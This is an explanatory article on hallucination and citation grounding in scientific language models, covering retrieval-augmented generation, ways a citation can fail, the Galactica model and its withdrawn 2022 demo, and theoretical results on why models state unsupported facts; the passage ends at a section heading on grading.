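# Hallucination and source grounding in scientific language models

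## What a scientific language model is and what a citation must do

A scientific language model is a language model trained mainly on scientific text, or built to answer questions from it. Such models summarise research and answer questions about it, often with journal-style references. Some of their statements have no support in the literature, and some of their references cite works that do not exist. Researchers call this hallucination and try to remedy it through grounding, which means basing each statement on identifiable source material.

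*A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) divides the history of scientific language models into four overlapping phases. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers adapted BERT, an early language model, to research papers. The adapted models helped software process scientific text but were poor at writing it. Much larger models followed from 2020 to 2022, including Galactica, which Meta released and withdrew in November 2022. Developers then trained models to follow instructions in ordinary language, and since 2023 they have built agents that plan and carry out research over many steps. People also put scientific questions to general-purpose chatbots, and the references these chatbots give need the same checks as those from scientific models.

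### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a question x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

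p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Training sets these probabilities. Developers collect a large body of text, the training corpus, and have the model predict each next token in it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Text-Guided Molecular Discovery* (2025) attributes the abilities of large models mostly to applying this procedure to vast corpora and models with billions of weights.

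Most groups build a scientific language model by adapting a foundation model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a foundation model as a large neural network that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. SciGLM, for example, builds on the general model ChatGLM and adds training on 254,000 instruction examples from several sciences.

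The formula above contains no term for truth. These models get a great deal right because true sentences that appear often in the corpus are usually probable, but a false sentence in the right style can be probable too.

### Answering from weights and answering from retrieved text

The simpler way for a model to answer a scientific question is from its weights alone. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, call the weights "parametric memory" and note that developers cannot easily revise or extend what they hold, or see what a given prediction rests on. Any reference the model adds to such an answer is also predicted token by token.

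The other way is to search first. Lewis and colleagues gave it the name retrieval-augmented generation, and their system shows the steps. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A second network does the same for the question. A search program, the retriever, picks the passages whose vectors match the question's vector best. The generator, an ordinary language model, then receives the question together with a passage and predicts the answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

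p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the weight the retriever gives a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability the generator assigns to the answer given that passage. A scientific system uses a collection of papers instead of Wikipedia.

Retrieval makes an answer easier to check, because a reader can open the passage, and easier to update, because a librarian or developer can replace the passage. But the generator computes p(y | x, z) with the same weights as before, so even when a sentence follows a retrieved passage, its content may still come from training.

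### What counts as a hallucination

In computer vision, "hallucination" once had a favourable meaning. It described useful invention, such as adding plausible detail to a low-resolution picture (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*). Machine translation researchers later applied the word to output unrelated to the source sentence. The standard definition, according to Ji and colleagues, is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

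That definition presupposes a source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a generated summary gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is a summary that mentions COVID-19 vaccine trials in China when the article does not mention China.

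A summary may add information that is true but not supported by its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election. One model's summary and a journalist's summary both correctly placed it in 2016, but a reader who had only the article could not have confirmed the date.

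Whether a statement is true is therefore a separate question from whether it agrees with a source. Ji and colleagues use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each without the other. In the first, a document wrongly places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but contradicts the source. In the second, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the site of the most recent Summer Games. After the Paris Games this is false, but it agrees with the training data.

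Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as hallucination. Bang and colleagues limit the term to conflicts with the input or the training data, so under their definition the outdated answer about Tokyo is only a factual error. Yang and colleagues also count conflicts with world knowledge. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) includes even correct statements if no training text supports them.

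*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the disagreement over what hallucination means to an unstated choice about what counts as the truth. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, when asked where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering may not, because it is true. The paper proposes naming a reference (a document, a database or the real world) and a rule for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown relative to that reference, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false, so unknown claims alone do not make it one.

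That last step is too lenient for scientific answers. A reader follows a reference to find the evidence for a statement, so a statement without evidence is unhelpful even if nobody can refute it. It is better to use the wider definition, in which a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or that the available sources do not support. The term does not imply a wish to mislead. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) separates hallucination from human misinformation on this ground, since a program that predicts likely words has no beliefs and no intention to deceive.

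### Five questions about a citation

A citation is an attribution: it links a statement to the source said to support it. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, point out that people use "hallucination" for several different faults in this link. The reference may get the details of a real work wrong, it may match no real work, or it may credit a real work with something that is not in it. Two further faults lie outside their list. The cited work may have played no part in producing the answer, and the work may be unsound. A reader can therefore ask five things:

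1. Does the cited work exist?
2. Does the reference describe it correctly?
3. Does the work support the statement?
4. Did the answer come from the work?
5. Is the work itself reliable?

The following sentence is invented, as are the drug, the authors and the journal.

> Dorvapine lowers systolic blood pressure by about 8 mmHg in adults with chronic kidney disease (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2021, "Dorvapine in chronic kidney disease: a randomised trial", *Annals of Renal Therapeutics* 14, 212–220).

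Suppose that Okafor and Lindqvist never wrote this article. The reference is then fabricated, but a reader cannot tell by looking at it. Kidney specialists with those surnames may exist, and the journal may have published a volume 14 in 2021. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes this pattern, in which each part of the reference looks right but the combination matches no publication. According to *GhostCite* (2026), models produce such references by combining names, journals and terms that are probable for a research field, and the rigid format of a reference makes it easy to imitate. Readers can check whether the article exists by searching bibliographic databases, though a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one because no database lists everything.

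A reference can lead to a real publication but give the wrong author, year, journal or page range. Liu, Jin and colleagues class these faults as metadata errors. A patient reader can still find the work. The digital object identifier, a code that publishers assign to each article, may also be wrong and belong to another paper. Human authors made mistakes like these long before language models existed, as *GhostCite* notes, so a wrong year does not prove that a machine wrote the reference.

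The line between a damaged reference and a fabricated one is not sharp. If a generated title closely paraphrases a real one, a checker has to decide how much difference to allow. *CiteCheck* (2026) sorts references into exact matches, minor corruptions and major fabrications. It also places reference checking one level before claim checking, because checking a reference doesn't require reading the article.

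**A real work that does not support the statement.** Suppose next that every detail of the reference is correct, but the trial measured protein in the urine and did not report blood pressure. Someone has to read the article to find this out. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking whether an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. Nobody who has read the trial article would affirm that, according to Okafor and Lindqvist, dorvapine lowers systolic blood pressure by about 8 mmHg. A closely related term is entailment, which means that if a passage is true, the statement it entails must also be true.

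To apply the test to a sentence such as "it lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg", the reader must first work out from the preceding sentences which drug and which patients are meant. The source need not contain the statement word for word, because Rashkin and colleagues allow inference and simple arithmetic. An article that gives average pressures of 148 mmHg on placebo and 140 mmHg on dorvapine supports a difference of 8. The support is only partial if the trial enrolled only kidney patients with diabetes and the answer refers to a broader group. Two common scores, citation recall and citation precision, extend this check from single sentences to whole answers.

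**A citation can name a supporting work that the model did not use.** Suppose that the article does report a fall of 8 mmHg, but the model generated the figure from its weights, and the system then searched for an article that agreed and attached the reference. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It distinguishes citation correctness, meaning that the document supports the statement, from citation faithfulness, meaning that the model relied on the document. Comparing the sentence with the article cannot reveal the fault, because the two agree. An investigator has to examine the system, for instance by altering the article and seeing whether the answer changes. The fault matters because the agreement may be a coincidence. If the article had reported a fall of 3 mmHg, the same process could have produced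 the same 8 with the same reference. A model can also draw on an article but garble it, giving an answer that the article does not support.

**A work that is not reliable.** Finally, suppose the article exists, the reference is accurate and the model took the figure from the article. The trial had fourteen patients, half of them dropped out, and the journal has since retracted the article. The citation has done all it can, but a doctor still should not act on the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a false statement can pass their test. Shao reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which places generated answers above search results, presented as fact a claim that microscopic bees power computers, citing an April Fool's article.

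Dorvapine might still lower blood pressure by 8 mmHg in all five cases. But the reader has lost the reason to believe that it does or, where the model did not use the article, the assurance that the system's claim would have changed if the evidence had been different.

### Output with no citation to check

Some scientific models produce no prose. *Protein Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys models that predict the structure of proteins, label their functions and design new ones. Other models generate small molecules as strings of symbols for atoms and bonds. These outputs can be unsupported in the same sense as a sentence can. A string may look like a molecule but give a carbon atom five bonds where chemistry normally allows four, or a model may assign a protein a function for which nobody has evidence. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* says that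 fluent output is not enough, and that results must respect physical laws, the rules of chemical bonding and what is biologically feasible. These outputs usually come with no reference to check. Software can catch a violation of bonding rules, but whether a designed protein folds and works has to be tested in the laboratory.

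## How Galactica predicted citations and why its demo was withdrawn

In 2022, a team at Meta trained Galactica to answer scientific questions from its weights alone. It could write prose with references, and it could write molecules and proteins as strings of symbols. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Galactica* as a possible successor to the search engine, which finds documents but leaves the reader to combine what they contain. The model generated its references from its weights too, and within two days of the public launch users were sharing examples of cited papers that did not exist.

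### A selected corpus

Galactica's training corpus contained 106 billion tokens, and 48 million scientific papers supplied 83% of them. Most of the rest came from computer code, encyclopedias, textbooks, databases of molecules and proteins, and a heavily filtered slice of the web. General-purpose models of the time learned from more text, selected less carefully; half of the corpus for Google's PaLM, for example, was social media conversations. Taylor and colleagues thought a smaller collection of good text would make a better scientific model. They trained five versions, with 125 million to 120 billion parameters (weights), on about four passes through the corpus.

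Of the 48 million papers in the corpus, about 40 million were included only as abstracts because their full text was not open access. Abstracts rarely cite anything, so the model must have learned to cite mainly from the remaining 8 million or so full-text papers.

The team selected publications and did not check individual claims. Semantic Scholar was one of the three large sources of full text, and the team dropped its papers in languages other than English, whole fields such as psychology and economics, and journals whose papers averaged fewer than about one citation each. Filters like these may raise the average quality of the text, but they do not identify which statements are true. The citation filter also reduces the amount of little-cited research in the data.

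### Citing by predicting a title

Before training, the team used software to find the citations in each paper and rewrote them in a single format. They replaced each bracketed number or name with the cited paper's title and its first author's surname, placed between a marker that opens the reference and one that closes it. Taylor and colleagues give an example from *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Where that paper cites the source of an older design called long short-term memory, Galactica's corpus has "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" between the two markers.

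The rest of the training is ordinary next-token prediction. In the corpus a title always follows the opening marker, so the model learns to make the words of titles probable there, especially titles cited in similar passages. To get a reference, a user types a sentence and ends it with the opening marker, and the model continues it like any other text. The probability of a title is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the model does not check the title against a list of existing papers. Asked for the source of ResNet, an image-recognition network, the model should produce "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He". But many other words are plausible after "Deep Residual Learning for", and some of them lead to titles that no paper has.

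The same mechanism lets the model find papers that share no keywords with the question. In one example, a passage about numerical integration says that two methods, FW and FWLS, converge faster than random sampling. Galactica predicted the missing citation as "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms, Bach". FW stands for Frank-Wolfe, also called the conditional gradient method, so the title fits the passage although it repeats none of the terms in the sentence.

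### Titles or codes

The team could have identified each paper by an arbitrary code of letters and digits instead of its title. Such a code is unrelated to the paper's subject, so the model would have to memorise it, whereas the model can partly work out a title from the topic. That ability also lets the model make up a convincing title for a paper that does not exist.

To compare the two formats, Taylor and colleagues trained one model of 6.7 billion parameters on each. They then gave both models the names of 1,705 machine learning methods and asked for the paper that introduced each one. The results, in per cent, depend heavily on how often the corpus mentions the paper:

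| Mentions of the paper | Titles: correct | Titles: hallucinated | Titles: incorrect | Codes: correct | Codes: hallucinated | Codes: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 54.5 | 31.7 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 94.7 |
| 5–9 | 36.3 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| 25–49 | 53.4 | 8.7 | 37.9 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 56.3 |
| 100–499 | 64.6 | 8.3 | 27.1 | 63.5 | 1.0 | 35.4 |
| 500 or more | 78.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 78.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |

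The paper does not define "hallucinated" and "incorrect" answers, but the natural reading is that a hallucinated answer matches no known paper and an incorrect one names a real paper other than the right one. On that reading, the model trained on titles invented a reference for more than half of the methods whose papers the corpus mentions once, and for none of those with 500 mentions or more. A second test, on 4,735 datasets, showed a similar pattern, with invented references falling from 62.5% to 6.1% as mentions increased. Language models generally make more errors on facts they rarely saw in training, including references.

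With codes, the model invented far fewer references, but its citations of rarely mentioned papers were almost always wrong. These errors are also harder to notice, because a database search would usually expose an invented title but not a real, irrelevant paper. Even for the most cited papers, codes were only as accurate as titles. The team's choice of titles was therefore reasonable for a model that suggests references to people who will check them.

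The team writes in the main text that titles are more prone to hallucination "at lower scales", meaning in smaller models. But the appendix reports only one size of model, so it shows how the rate of invented titles varies with the number of mentions but not with model size. Larger models may well invent fewer titles, since they predict citations more accurately, but the paper doesn't give a rate for the 120-billion-parameter version.

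### Three tests of citation accuracy

Taylor and colleagues used three tests to measure how often the model, at every size, predicted the expected paper. The first test used 644 machine learning methods and datasets, each paired with the paper that introduced it. A typical prompt was "in this paper we use ResNet method", followed by the marker that opens a citation. The second test used 110 concepts from other sciences, such as the Breit-Wigner distribution in physics. The third used 1,869 passages from arXiv papers set aside for validation. The team cut off each passage just before a citation and asked the model for the reference that the paper had cited.

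Galactica's developers compared the model with two kinds of search program. Keyword search looked for the prompt's words in an index of titles, abstracts and snippets of text around earlier citations. Vector search compared numerical representations of the prompt and each paper, as the retriever of Lewis and colleagues does. The better of its two versions had extra training on 10 million pairs of passages and cited papers.

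| System | Machine learning concepts | Concepts from other sciences | Citations in running text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Vector search with extra training | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

The largest model beat both search programs on all three tests. Its proportional lead was largest on running text, the task closest to how a scientist would use it when writing a paper, but it still missed the expected reference in 63.4% of cases on that test.

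That figure doesn't show how often the model invented papers, because the accuracy score counts all misses alike. A miss may be an invented title, a real paper on the wrong subject, or a real paper that would have served as well as the one cited. The score also hides a difference between the systems. The search programs may choose poorly, but they can't invent papers because they pick from an index of existing ones. A scientist might reasonably prefer the model for its higher accuracy, but weighing that against the risk of invention requires knowing how many of its misses were invented.

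The model did best on the second test, in which it had to cite the paper that introduced a named concept. Such papers tend to be widely cited, and the ablation had already shown that the model does best on widely cited papers.

### The pull of popular papers

A model that falls back on famous papers when it is unsure would send still more citations to work that already has many. To look for this, Taylor and colleagues used the passages from the third test. They counted how often each correct reference appears in the corpus, did the same for each predicted reference, and compared the two sets of counts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

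D = max over n of | F_predicted(n) − F_true(n) |

Here F(n) is the share of references that appear at most n times in the corpus, and D is the largest gap between the two curves. Small models were biased towards popular papers. The gap shrank as the models grew, but the team reported that the largest model still had some of this bias and probably needed additional components before production use.

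A small distance means the model cites famous and obscure papers in about the right proportions. But a model could match the overall distribution perfectly and still cite the wrong paper in every sentence.

The bias mattered to the team because they planned a citation tool, which could make well-known papers even better known. In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor, the project's research lead, says the team had an agreement with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build in a writing assistant that would supply citations on request. Taylor also recalls that when the model could not identify a paper to cite, it sometimes cited a general review article. Such a reference looks credible because it is real and roughly on topic, but the review may not contain the specific finding.

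Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon (2025), in *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, raise a broader concern about letting one model order the literature. They argue that discovery depends partly on chance encounters, which become less likely when what scientists are shown is tightly controlled. The citation tests do not address this concern, because they score a model on how well it reproduces the citations that authors have already chosen.

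### What Meta had disclosed

By the time of the launch, the team had published Galactica's results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The largest version chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM, two larger general-purpose models. Taylor and colleagues called Galactica's score low in absolute terms and concluded that, since the model was trained on good text, poor data could not be the only reason language models struggle with the test.

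Meta's developers are blunter in the model card, *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, which describes the model's uses and limits. They write that the model is "often prone to hallucination" and that training on good academic text does not prevent this, especially for concepts that few papers discuss or cite. They advise against production use without safeguards. In the paper, they also call for a layer of software to verify what a model generates, and they see a strong case for adding retrieval in later work.

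These warnings weaken the original case for selecting the corpus. The selection may have improved Galactica's knowledge, but the model was still just as likely to write a title, date or definition when it had little information to base it on.

### Two days in November

Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on Tuesday 15 November 2022. Visitors could request literature reviews, encyclopedia articles, lecture notes and answers to questions. On the site, Meta called the model "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe", according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that, given a text, Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism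 of the work*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the tweet.

Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled* reports that the site also carried warnings that users should verify the output and that text could look authentic and confident but still be wrong.

Some users tried to provoke the model. One got an encyclopedia entry on a fictional research paper about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Others got articles on the history of bears in space, which Marcus shared in *A Few Words About Bullshit* along with a friend's examples of bogus mathematics and science. These examples show that the model would write up a false premise in the style of science, but they are little evidence of how it handled ordinary questions.

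The more informative tests came from people who asked about their own subjects. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried several topics and reported that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Vice describes examples in which Galactica credited real researchers with nonexistent papers and referred to nonexistent code repositories. Two researchers writing in The Conversation asked it to explain technical concepts from their own fields. The answers used the right vocabulary but confused the details of related algorithms. The researchers argued that if only an expert can spot the errors in an explanation, it is of no use to the people who need one.

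Mathematicians who use Lean, a program for checking proofs, also tried the demo. Van Doorn and Commelin (2022) shared results in the community's chat. When asked about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to verify a modern theorem in Lean, Galactica described a video game and named a studio and a publisher. When asked to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, it produced well-formed notation for a different claim, that if an odd prime p divides aᵖ + bᵖ − cᵖ, then p divides a, b or c. This is false for p = 3, a = b = 1 and c = 2, because the expression equals −6, which is divisible by 3, while neither 1 nor 2 is.

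The demo's filter for offensive topics also caused problems. Vice reports that the computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", even though AIDS is a major subject of medical research.

Taylor later attributed part of the citation problem to the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The program raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperatures near zero, it almost always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make the other tokens more likely to be picked. Taylor told Lambert that the team had raised the temperature to 0.7 for the demo because the prose read better that way, although it made the citations less accurate.

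Suppose a model is generating a ten-token title, and at each step the right token has a probability of 0.95 and a single wrong token has 0.05. Always choosing the most probable token produces the right title every time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raises the right token's probability to about 0.985 at each step, but the whole title is right only about 86% of the time.

This may well explain errors about papers the model knew. It explains less about obscure papers, for which the most probable title may be invented. Many invented titles appeared in the ablation, and Taylor describes the higher temperature as a change for the demo. The team had also indexed the references by title for its keyword search, so it could easily have looked up every generated title and flagged those without a match. The users' examples show no sign of such a check.

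### The critics and Meta's replies

On Thursday 17 November, Meta took the demo offline but left the models available to researchers. Critics agreed that the output was unreliable but objected to different things.

Black was mainly concerned about the scientific record. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) sets out his argument. He predicted that fluent text of this kind would get into real submissions, where reviewers would struggle to detect it. Researchers would receive citations for papers they never wrote, and later authors would copy those citations into their own work. Black called the result an era of "deep scientific fakes" and thought a general warning about hallucination was too weak to prevent it. The demo had shown that the model could write such text and references, but the rest of his argument was a prediction about how authors and reviewers would behave.

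Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to how Meta had promoted Galactica. He said Meta had offered it as a place to get facts, but it behaved like a game in which autocomplete finishes a half-written sentence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, feared a sharp rise in misinformation. By his count, 85% of a biography that Galactica had written of him was wrong. He said a decent system would have looked such facts up online.

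LeCun first responded publicly to the withdrawal by complaining, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" LeCun gave a fuller defence in the comments under the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*, describing Galactica as a research project and a "super predictive keyboard" that suggests what an author may want to type next, including references. LeCun wrote that many critics had fed it absurd prompts, and compared this to calling for a ban on kitchen knives because people can stab one another with them. The blog's author replied that if Meta wanted the public to find weaknesses, absurd prompts were a legitimate way to do so.

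The keyboard comparison has some merit. An author who knows the literature can accept good suggestions and ignore bad ones, and Taylor and colleagues say they used Galactica this way to find missing citations for their own paper. Another commenter on the blog posted an unedited article that the demo had written about word embeddings, a standard technique for representing words as vectors. The article is broadly accurate, but word embeddings are a heavily documented topic in machine learning, whereas the Liquid Tensor Experiment was a specialised project. Two examples are weak evidence, but the contrast fits the model card's warning about less popular concepts.

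LeCun's defence does not address the complaint from Black and the writers in The Conversation, who had asked ordinary questions about subjects they knew. It is also hard to reconcile with the launch tweet, which promised a whole paper with relevant references. Users who believed that promise had no reason to treat each cited title as a guess.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2023), Taylor conceded that a team of eight had been overstretched and had released a demo of a base model "without checks". A base model has had only its initial training, with none on how to respond to users. The team had placed four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo and assumed that people would take it in good faith. It also wanted to learn what scientists would ask. Taylor told Lambert that the team knew a demo might be premature but was trying to keep up with much larger groups, and that the criticism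 was overblown.

People at Meta gave different accounts of why the demo was withdrawn. Officially, Meta said only that it had "paused" the demo and appreciated the feedback. LeCun wrote that the team made the decision because it was distraught at the reaction, and that neither management nor public relations staff were behind it. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta withdrew the demo so that it would not mislead people into using it, and that Meta should have released it with a guide to responsible use. Taylor hinted to Lambert at undisclosed reasons that would astonish people. Public criticism clearly preceded the withdrawal and contributed to it, but the published accounts do not establish the deciding reason.

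### Did Galactica hallucinate less than other models?

Pineau also told VentureBeat that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific literature. She thought its errors surprised people because they expected a finished product. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later with the same weakness and became very popular, so the hostile reception alone does not show that Galactica was unusually bad. Checking Pineau's claim that it hallucinated less requires measurements.

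Some of Meta's own results support Pineau. Galactica scored 26% on TruthfulQA, higher than OPT and BLOOM, though it still chose wrongly on about three questions in four. The evidence from equations is stronger. Taylor and colleagues gave several models the names of 434 well-known equations and asked for the formulas. Galactica got 68.2% right, against 49.0% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, 21.4% for BLOOM and 8.9% for OPT. A wrong formula offered as the right one is a hallucination in the broad sense, so Galactica hallucinated less than these models on this task.

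The advantage disappears on biomedical facts, however. Galactica answered 8.0% correctly on the BioLAMA test, slightly behind GPT-3 at 8.4% and BLOOM at 9.7%, even though Galactica's corpus included 21 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the form of the prompts made the test hard for every model. Even so, the result does not support a general claim that scientific training reduces false statements.

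Much of the criticism concerned references, but Meta published no comparison of Galactica's references with those of another language model. The three citation tests compared Galactica with search programs, which cannot invent a paper, and the ablation compared two versions of Galactica. The team also did not count false statements in long generated articles, the kind of text that visitors to the demo mostly saw. Pineau's statement therefore holds for recalling equations and, by a small margin, for one test of common falsehoods, but Meta's published evidence neither supports nor refutes it for invented references.

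## Why language models state things they have no support for

Galactica invented titles mainly for papers that its corpus rarely mentioned. A 2023 mathematical argument, which several papers have since extended, predicts that any base model will make errors on rare facts, whatever its design. Developers train base models further to produce assistants, which can decline to answer. Assistants still guess, partly because of how people grade them and partly because a familiar name can make them answer when they would otherwise decline.

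### Facts that appear once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a fact arbitrary if no rule can predict it. Their example is what a certain woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. If the training corpus leaves out such a fact, a model cannot work it out from the rest. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and use it to work out that 572 is smaller than 120,523.

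An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing shows how much a corpus is missing. Count the facts in the corpus, including repeats, and call the total n. Then, for the next facts from the same source:

share that the corpus lacks ≈ (number of facts that appear exactly once) / n

This works because the next entry from the source is much like an entry removed from the corpus at random. The chance that the remaining entries do not contain the removed entry's fact is exactly the share of entries whose facts appear only once. If that share is 20%, about 20% of the entries the source produces next will state facts that are not in the corpus.

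Kalai and Vempala need four premises to get from missing facts to false statements:

1. The training text contains no errors. Real text does, so this premise favours the model.
2. Nothing in the corpus separates a true statement that it lacks from a false one.
3. Plausible false statements far outnumber true ones.
4. The model is calibrated, in a special sense. If one groups statements by the probability the model gives them, each group has the same total probability in the model's output as in the source.

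Suppose again that 20% of the entries appear once. A model that only repeated the corpus would give the facts in it a total probability of 100%, although they make up only about 80% of what the source produces. That would break the fourth premise, so a calibrated model must spend about 20% of its output on statements outside the corpus. By the second premise it cannot pick out the true ones, and by the third nearly all the candidates are false. The simplest form of the result holds for at least 99% of training sets:

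hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts that appear once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when the corpus is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should get about half of its statements about lunches wrong.

Kalai and Vempala did not think this explained invented references. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, on an institution's website and in several indexes. If most papers appear many times, the bound is close to zero and invented references must have another cause, perhaps a model's limited capacity. Galactica's results partly support their view, because the model also invented titles in place of papers that its corpus mentioned several times.

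But a corpus can contain much less than the whole web, and Galactica's had only abstracts for most papers. Also, even if a paper's title appears fifty times, only one sentence in the corpus may link it to the finding a user asks about. The argument about rare facts still applies to that link.

### Recognising valid statements and generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach the earlier result by a route that also covers other kinds of error. They compare generating a valid statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, because one can look up the probability it gives the statement and treat a high probability as a "yes". If the model judges badly in this way, it must also generate errors:

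err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the sizes of the two sets.
- err is the probability that the base model generates a statement from E.
- err_iiv is the share of wrong answers on the yes-or-no test, which the paper calls "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test items are valid statements, sampled as they occur in the training distribution, and half are random members of E. The model's answer counts as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|.
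- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above that threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

Take an invented corpus of 100 million references, 20 million of which appear once, and assume 1,000 plausible fake references for every real one. By Turing's estimate, real references that the corpus lacks have a total probability of about 20% in the training distribution. The model cannot tell these from fakes, so suppose it puts both below the threshold. It then rejects 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole test. If it makes no other mistakes, err_iiv is 0.10 and

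err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 0.001 − δ = 0.199 − δ

One can check this by adding up the probabilities. When δ is zero, the model gives 80% of its probability to references above the threshold and 20% to those below. Each real reference below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|, or 0.1%. The rest, at least 19.9%, goes to fakes. Moving the missing references above the threshold would not help, because the fakes that look like them would move up too. If half of all fakes were above the threshold, they would make up at least half of the model's output.

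A second theorem in the paper covers questions and allows "I don't know" as an answer. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of candidates. With N training examples and a share sr of questions that the data answers exactly once, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

|E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the smallest |E_c| of any question. For 100 million examples, sr = 0.2 and 999 wrong answers per question, the bound is about 0.183 − δ. The paper also proves that an efficient method can produce a calibrated model that would err at most 20.1% of the time with these numbers, so the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

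The assumption that answers are random does not fit references perfectly, because a model can predict from a topic which words a title is likely to contain, as Galactica did. This narrows the possible titles, but seldom to one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each produced a plausible title on machine learning and a year, but every title and year was wrong.

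Training tends to give base models a small δ. Suppose a model gives too little total probability to the statements above the threshold. Multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly above one, and rescaling the rest, would improve its predictions of the training text. Training makes such adjustments until they stop helping, at which point δ is zero. The argument does not depend on the model predicting one word at a time.

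Missing facts are only one cause of error. Bang and colleagues also list contradictory or noisy training data and faults in the model itself. Kalai and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a faulty model. When they asked it ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The rule for counting letters is widely known, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "SEE" rather than as separate letters.

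### Grading that rewards a guess

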